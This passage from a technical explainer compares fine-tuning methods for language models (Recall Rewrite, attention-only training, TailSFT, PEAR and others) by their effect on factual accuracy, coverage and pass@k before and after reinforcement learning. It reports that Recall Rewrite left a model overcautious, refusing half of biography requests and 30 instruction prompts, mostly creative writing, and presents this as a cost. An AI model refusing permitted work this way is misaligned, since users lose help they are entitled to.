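*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to long answers. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into claims and tests the starting model with five questions about each factual claim. Another model then rewrites the answer without the claims that the starting model can't recall consistently, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

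| Training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| written by the starting model | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| unlikely claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite halved the number of correct claims, mainly because the model refused half the requests for biographies. The biographies it did write contained about ten correct claims each, the same as after ordinary SFT, and eight incorrect ones instead of eighteen. Some of this improvement comes from skipping obscure people. The model also became too cautious on an instruction-following test, where it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing.

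A further experiment kept 302 refusals in the training set and varied the other answers. When those answers contained only facts the model knew, it refused to write 214 biographies. It refused 13 when half of the factual claims in those answers were unknown to it, and 4 when all of them were. The refusals apparently taught the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge only if the other answers stayed within those limits.

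### Teaching a style without altering knowledge

If the developer wants to teach the model only a tone or a layout, facts the model doesn't know have no value in the training set, and removing them is reasonable. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

In Becker and colleagues' experiments, having the starting model write the answers didn't help, because its answers contain its own false beliefs. But removing claims to which the model gave a low probability cut incorrect claims in the biographies by about a third and lost almost no correct ones. Filtering by likelihood works well here because the developer doesn't want the model to learn the removed facts.

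Another option is to leave the data unchanged and restrict which parameters can change. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, the model learned to answer in the required form but learned only 1% of the facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on other known facts.

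They also tried this on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca. A judge model preferred Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers 38.8% of the time before training, 50.5% after SFT, 47.2% after attention-only training and 52.3% after training with the KL penalty. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after SFT, 86.0% after attention-only training and 85.2% with the penalty. For ordinary instruction data, the penalty taught the style at least as well as SFT and protected known facts nearly as well as attention-only training, without requiring the data to be sorted.

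## Training more on what the model has not yet learned

Masks and small weights reduce training on whatever is hardest for the model. The opposite approach is to stop training on answers the model has already learned and spend the remaining steps on the others. TailSFT, which Malladi and colleagues built to prepare models for RL, takes this approach.

### How TailSFT chooses what to skip

Before training, TailSFT uses the starting model to compute the average loss per token for every answer in the dataset. During training, it computes the loss again for each answer in the current batch and subtracts the starting loss. It then skips a set fraction of the batch, choosing the answers whose loss has fallen most, and takes an ordinary SFT step on the rest, with every token at full weight. On two of the three coding datasets, it skipped two of every eight answers. On the third and in mathematics,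 the skipped fraction rose steadily from zero to a half over the run.

Skipping the answers whose loss has fallen most is different from skipping those with the lowest loss. Suppose answer A's loss has gone from 0.3 to 0.2 and answer B's from 2.0 to 0.9. A rule that skips low-loss answers would skip A, even though training has hardly changed its loss, whereas TailSFT skips B because its loss has fallen more. An answer with many acceptable wordings has a high loss even under a good model, so its current loss alone doesn't show whether the model has learned it. Subtracting the starting loss roughly corrects for this.

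The name TailSFT is slightly misleading, because the method keeps A, which was likely from the start. But A has little effect on training because its tokens are likely.

### Coverage

Coverage describes whether a model can produce the good answers in a reasonable number of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it through the ratio between two probabilities:

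Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N.

Here y is an answer drawn from the data source, π_D(y | x) is the probability that the source gives it, and π(y | x) is the model's probability. Cov_N is the share of the source's answers for which the source's probability is at least N times the model's, so lower is better. If the source writes a particular proof 20% of the time and the model writes it 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 40. The proof is counted in Cov_N at N = 16 but not at N = 64, because a lower probability is enough when the model has more attempts.

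KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme answers can dominate it. If the source gives an answer one time in a thousand and the model never does, the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N rises by only 0.001. In an experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@k at large k. The source's probabilities are usually unknown, so Malladi and colleagues use pass@16 as a substitute.

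Coverage matters for RL because training can only reinforce answers the model produces. In GRPO, the RL method used in these studies, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains a correct one about 15% of the time, but this falls to about 1.6% if the chance is 0.1%.

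A model with higher accuracy can therefore be a worse starting point. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós et al., 2025) compares two imaginary models on two problems. One always solves the first problem and never the second, so its pass@k is 50% however many samples it draws. The other has a 10% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@1 is only 10% but its pass@16 is 81%.

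RL does little to bring back correct answers that have become rare. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows, for an idealised form of RL, that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that GRPO on programming problems raised pass@k at small k and lowered it at large k.

### A test on graphs

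Malladi and colleagues first tried filtering on a small model that finds routes through graphs. Each graph had exactly eight valid paths, and the pretraining data contained all eight equally often. The SFT data contained only one path per graph, chosen by a rule that depends on the whole graph, and only that path earned a reward. There were two kinds of graph with different correct paths, and one kind was more common.

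Standard SFT mostly taught the model the path that was right for the common kind. It gave the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but drawing more samples barely helped. Filtering out examples the model had already learned lowered pass@1 but raised pass@8 well above that of standard SFT.

TailSFT did slightly worse here than two filters that use only the current loss. Every path starts with a probability of about one in eight, so the starting loss only adds noise. The researchers also chose each filter's strength by its final pass@8, which slightly favours the filters.

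### The theorem and its assumption

The argument for comparing answers with their starting loss rests on a theorem about an ideal target distribution. It assumes that the target gives no probability to bad answers and keeps the starting model's relative preferences among good ones:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) if y is a good answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the starting model gives one correct solution a probability of 4%, another 1%, and wrong ones 95%. The target then gives the two correct solutions 80% and 20%.

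The theorem compares three rules. Standard SFT copies the frequencies in the sample, which can be far off for answers that appear only once. An absolute filter stops training on each answer once it reaches a probability α, which pushes all answers towards the same probability. The relative filter stops training on each answer once it is β times as likely as it was at the start. Malladi and colleagues prove that the relative filter with the best β has coverage at least as good as standard SFT and the absolute filter with the best α, and strictly better coverage in some cases.

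The example shows how modest this goal is. At N = 16, the correct solutions need only a sixteenth of their target probabilities, or 5% and 1.25%, and a β of about 1.25 is enough. At N = 20 or more, the starting model already has full coverage, so it is best not to train it. The theorem concerns what the model can still produce in repeated attempts, and a model that meets the goal at N = 16 could still be wrong 94% of the time.

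The proof also leaves out prompts and assumes that training ends as close as possible to the starting model. TailSFT itself skips a fraction of each batch instead of applying a fixed β. The assumption about the target fits a new format fairly well if experts who use the format otherwise write much as the model does. It fails if experts prefer a short proof that the model almost never writes, even when it answers correctly.

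### Results on mathematics and code

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the base model OLMo-3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets, and compared TailSFT with standard SFT in 18 combinations of dataset and test. Pass@16 was higher with TailSFT in 15 of them, by up to 16.8 points. Pass@1 was higher in nine and lower in nine. The table shows half of the combinations. In CruxEval-I and CruxEval-O, the model has to give a program's input or output, and in the other coding tests it has to write programs. The last column gives the coverage ratio, a diagnostic explained below.

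| Training data | Test | pass@1, SFT | pass@1, TailSFT | pass@16, before | pass@16, SFT | pass@16, TailSFT | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 18.3 | 7.60 |
| | OMEGA-500 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 0.90 |
| BigCode | MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 1.30 |
| | CruxEval-O | 4.2 | 13.2 | 32.1 | 24.2 | 41.0 | 2.87 |
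| Magicoder | CruxEval-I | 28.5 | 26.5 | 70.5 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 2.26 |
| | CruxEval-O | 12.9 | 16.2 | 32.1 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 0.73 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 75.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 0.54 |
| | HumanEval+ | 54.8 | 51.9 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 0.23 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 12.2 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 0.97 |

In several cases, TailSFT scores higher than standard SFT only because it lowers the starting model's performance less. On CruxEval-I, for example, standard SFT on Magicoder lowered pass@16 by almost 11 points, and TailSFT avoided most of that loss.

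On BigCode and Magicoder, the standard SFT runs in the table used a learning rate 1.5 times that of the TailSFT runs, which complicates the comparison because a higher rate generally lowered pass@16. For MBPP+, the paper also reports both methods at the same rate. TailSFT's advantage in pass@16 then fell from 4.1 points to 2.1 on BigCode and stayed about the same on Magicoder. Halving the rate for standard SFT gave a pass@16 of 79.5% on BigCode and 80.7% on Magicoder, both higher than TailSFT's results, but pass@1 was 3.9 and 1.5 points lower than TailSFT's. A lower learning rate can therefore preserve coverage too, but with lower accuracy than TailSFT.

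There is no such check for the 16.8-point gain on CruxEval-O, which may be partly due to the learning rate. Both methods used the same rate in eight of the 18 combinations. TailSFT raised pass@16 in five of those eight and lowered it in three, and these were the only three of the 18 in which it did not raise pass@16.

### After reinforcement learning

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, using four samples per problem and the same settings for both starting points. The table gives pass@1.

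| SFT data | Test | Before RL: SFT | Before RL: TailSFT | After RL: SFT | After RL: TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| BigCode | MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

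After RL, the TailSFT models were 1.2 to 3.9 points ahead in every comparison. In coding, they had all started with lower pass@1, so a developer who chose the SFT model with the higher pass@1 would have ended up with the worse model after RL. The two largest gains in coding come from the datasets with unequal learning rates, but the other three comparisons, without that problem, still show gains of 1.2 to 2.6 points. The reported margins of error cover repeated sampling from the trained models, not repeated training, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

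Pass@k at large k is a useful but imperfect predictor of performance after RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical RL. The models' ranking after RL did not always match their ranking before it, whether by pass@1 or by pass@k at large k.

### The coverage ratio

TailSFT should help most where standard SFT takes away answers the starting model could reach. The coverage ratio measures this loss using pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct, which it calculates from single-sample accuracy before and after standard SFT. It covers problems where the starting model's pass@16 is between 5% and 95%, and divides the sum of the decreases in pass@16 by the sum of the increases.

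Suppose SFT lowers the accuracy of a single sample from 10% to 2% on one problem and raises it from 15% to 60% on another. Average accuracy more than doubles. But coverage, the chance of at least one success in 16 samples, falls from 81% to 28% on the first problem and rises only from 93% to nearly 100% on the second. The loss in coverage is about seven times the gain.

In the OLMo experiments, the ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations. On the problems that the ratio covers, TailSFT improved pass@16 in ten of those 11 combinations and left it unchanged in one. Of the seven combinations with a ratio below 1, four improved and three got worse: OMEGA-500, and HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench after training on OpenCodeInstruct. A high ratio therefore suggests that TailSFT will help, but a low ratio does not predict whether it will.

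The test is not fully independent, because the ratio and the gain both use results from the standard SFT run. If that run scores badly by chance, both go up. Some of the ratios are also based on few problems, only 16 for AIME. And a developer has to complete a standard SFT run to compute the ratio, when it may be as easy by then to run TailSFT and compare the results.

### Other ways to favour difficult answers

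Chen, Raventós and colleagues build the number of attempts into the loss. If p is the probability of the whole correct answer, their loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

which is the standard loss on the event that at least one of N samples is correct. Its gradient equals the ordinary one multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 for very unlikely answers and shrinks once p passes about 1/N. With N = 256, the factor is 0.57 at p = 0.004 and 0.03 at p = 0.02.

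They developed the loss after seeing standard SFT reduce coverage. When they trained Llama-3-8B to answer MATH problems without showing its working, pass@1 rose from 4.4% after the first epoch to 7.4% after the fourth, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. By late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@256. Coverage fell less when the model learned from worked solutions instead. After five epochs, an approximate version of the new loss had a higher pass@64 than the standard loss (64.3% against 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% against 9.9%).

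A simpler scheme gives more weight to problems the model gets wrong. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each problem twice during training and weights the expert's answer by one minus the success rate. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both succeed. Because the 10,000 training problems were multiple-choice mathematics questions, a lucky guess can also lower the weight.

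For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 76.4% with SFT to 79.0%. It also raised pass@16 on AIME24 from 26.7% to 36.7%, which is three more problems out of 30. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did no better on MATH500 than with SFT, while GRPO raised its accuracy much more, to 36.2% compared with 24.2%. Random weights with the same average gave worse results than the success-based ones, so smaller steps alone don't explain the benefit.

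These weights depend on the problem, not on the likelihood of the expert's answer. If the model reliably solves a problem by a clumsy method, an elegant expert solution gets no weight, even if the model would never write it.

The same idea can also work within RL. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Ordinary GRPO almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely. They therefore reduced the reward for correct proofs that were among the more likely ones in their group, by up to a quarter, and still gave wrong proofs no reward, however unlikely they were.

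With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 training problems, the starting model solved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 during training. Adding the new reward and a stronger KL penalty raised this to 8,023, and also taking two update steps per batch raised it to 8,065. Even without the new reward, two steps and the stronger penalty gave 8,008. The second step works mainly on the unlikely proofs, because after the first step the likely ones have often reached the limit that GRPO places on each update.

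### Why opposite policies can both work

This approach conflicts with the earlier remedies partly because their aims differ. DFT can immediately make single answers more accurate, but the model loses diversity, and *PriFT* finds that DFT's pass@k soon stops rising as k grows. TailSFT trades single-answer accuracy for diversity, which helps only if the developer samples repeatedly or continues with RL. Sabbaghi and colleagues similarly start with SFT, which uses full weight while a new format is still unlikely, then switch to InfoSFT, which reduces the weight.

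When the aim is to retain old abilities, the two policies are similar because both limit how far training moves the model. A token mask excludes from the start the tokens that would change the model most, while TailSFT stops training on an answer once its probability has changed a lot. TailSFT was most dependable where standard SFT had destroyed coverage.

They also select different units. TailSFT drops whole answers but keeps every unlikely token in the rest, so the model can still learn a label such as "WORKING" from them.

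A difference in aims doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues also prepare models for RL but favour likely data. Their method, PEAR, weights each token by the probability that the model being trained gives to the rest of the answer, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote the answer. If two tokens remain, and the model that wrote them gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the model being trained gives them 0.1 each, the weight is 0.01/0.72, or about 0.014. The reasoning is that the model will rarely continue the answer this way during RL, so there is little point in teaching it the token that comes before. After RL on logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% with PEAR and 13.1% with standard SFT.

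However, PEAR does not simply favour likely tokens, because a token that is improbable for both models has a ratio of 1 and so does not reduce the weight. When the researchers masked unlikely tokens instead, the same model had the best score of all the methods before RL and the worst afterwards. This may be because masking makes the model more certain of the tokens it already rates as most likely, while PEAR mainly avoids answers the model could not complete. No one has yet tested PEAR and TailSFT on the same data, so it is not known which prepares a model better for RL.

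### When the tail consists of errors

Data quality is the other reason for the conflict. Loss truncation worked on news headlines because the unlikely ones were often wrong. A method that keeps whatever the model has failed to learn would keep those wrong headlines, since a model can't learn a random error from other examples. If 4% of the answers contain such errors, and TailSFT skips half of each batch but none of these answers, 8% of the remaining answers contain errors. Among the headlines, 35% required facts missing from the article, so the same calculation gives 70%.

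This is a worst case. Over several epochs, a model can memorise an error, and its loss then falls so far that TailSFT would start to skip it. A one-token error in a long answer, such as "82", also has little effect on the answer's average loss, so TailSFT would neither favour nor avoid it.

Checking the answers before training removes many errors. Malladi and colleagues kept only OpenCodeInstruct programs that had passed all their tests, but for Magicoder they checked little beyond whether the code was valid Python. Yet pass@16 rose on all five tests after training on Magicoder and fell on two after training on OpenCodeInstruct. Strict checking evidently did not determine where TailSFT helped, but the researchers did not add wrong answers to test how many the method can tolerate.

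A check can catch errors only in what it examines. Lean rejects any invalid proof, but comparing final results lets through faulty reasoning that ends on the right number, and unit tests miss errors in cases they don't cover. In the heat pump answer, a calculator would catch the wrong sum, but confirming the seven-year warranty requires a reliable product record. No such check can determine whether "Righto" is worth learning, because an unlikely answer can be correct and differ from the model's own only in taste.
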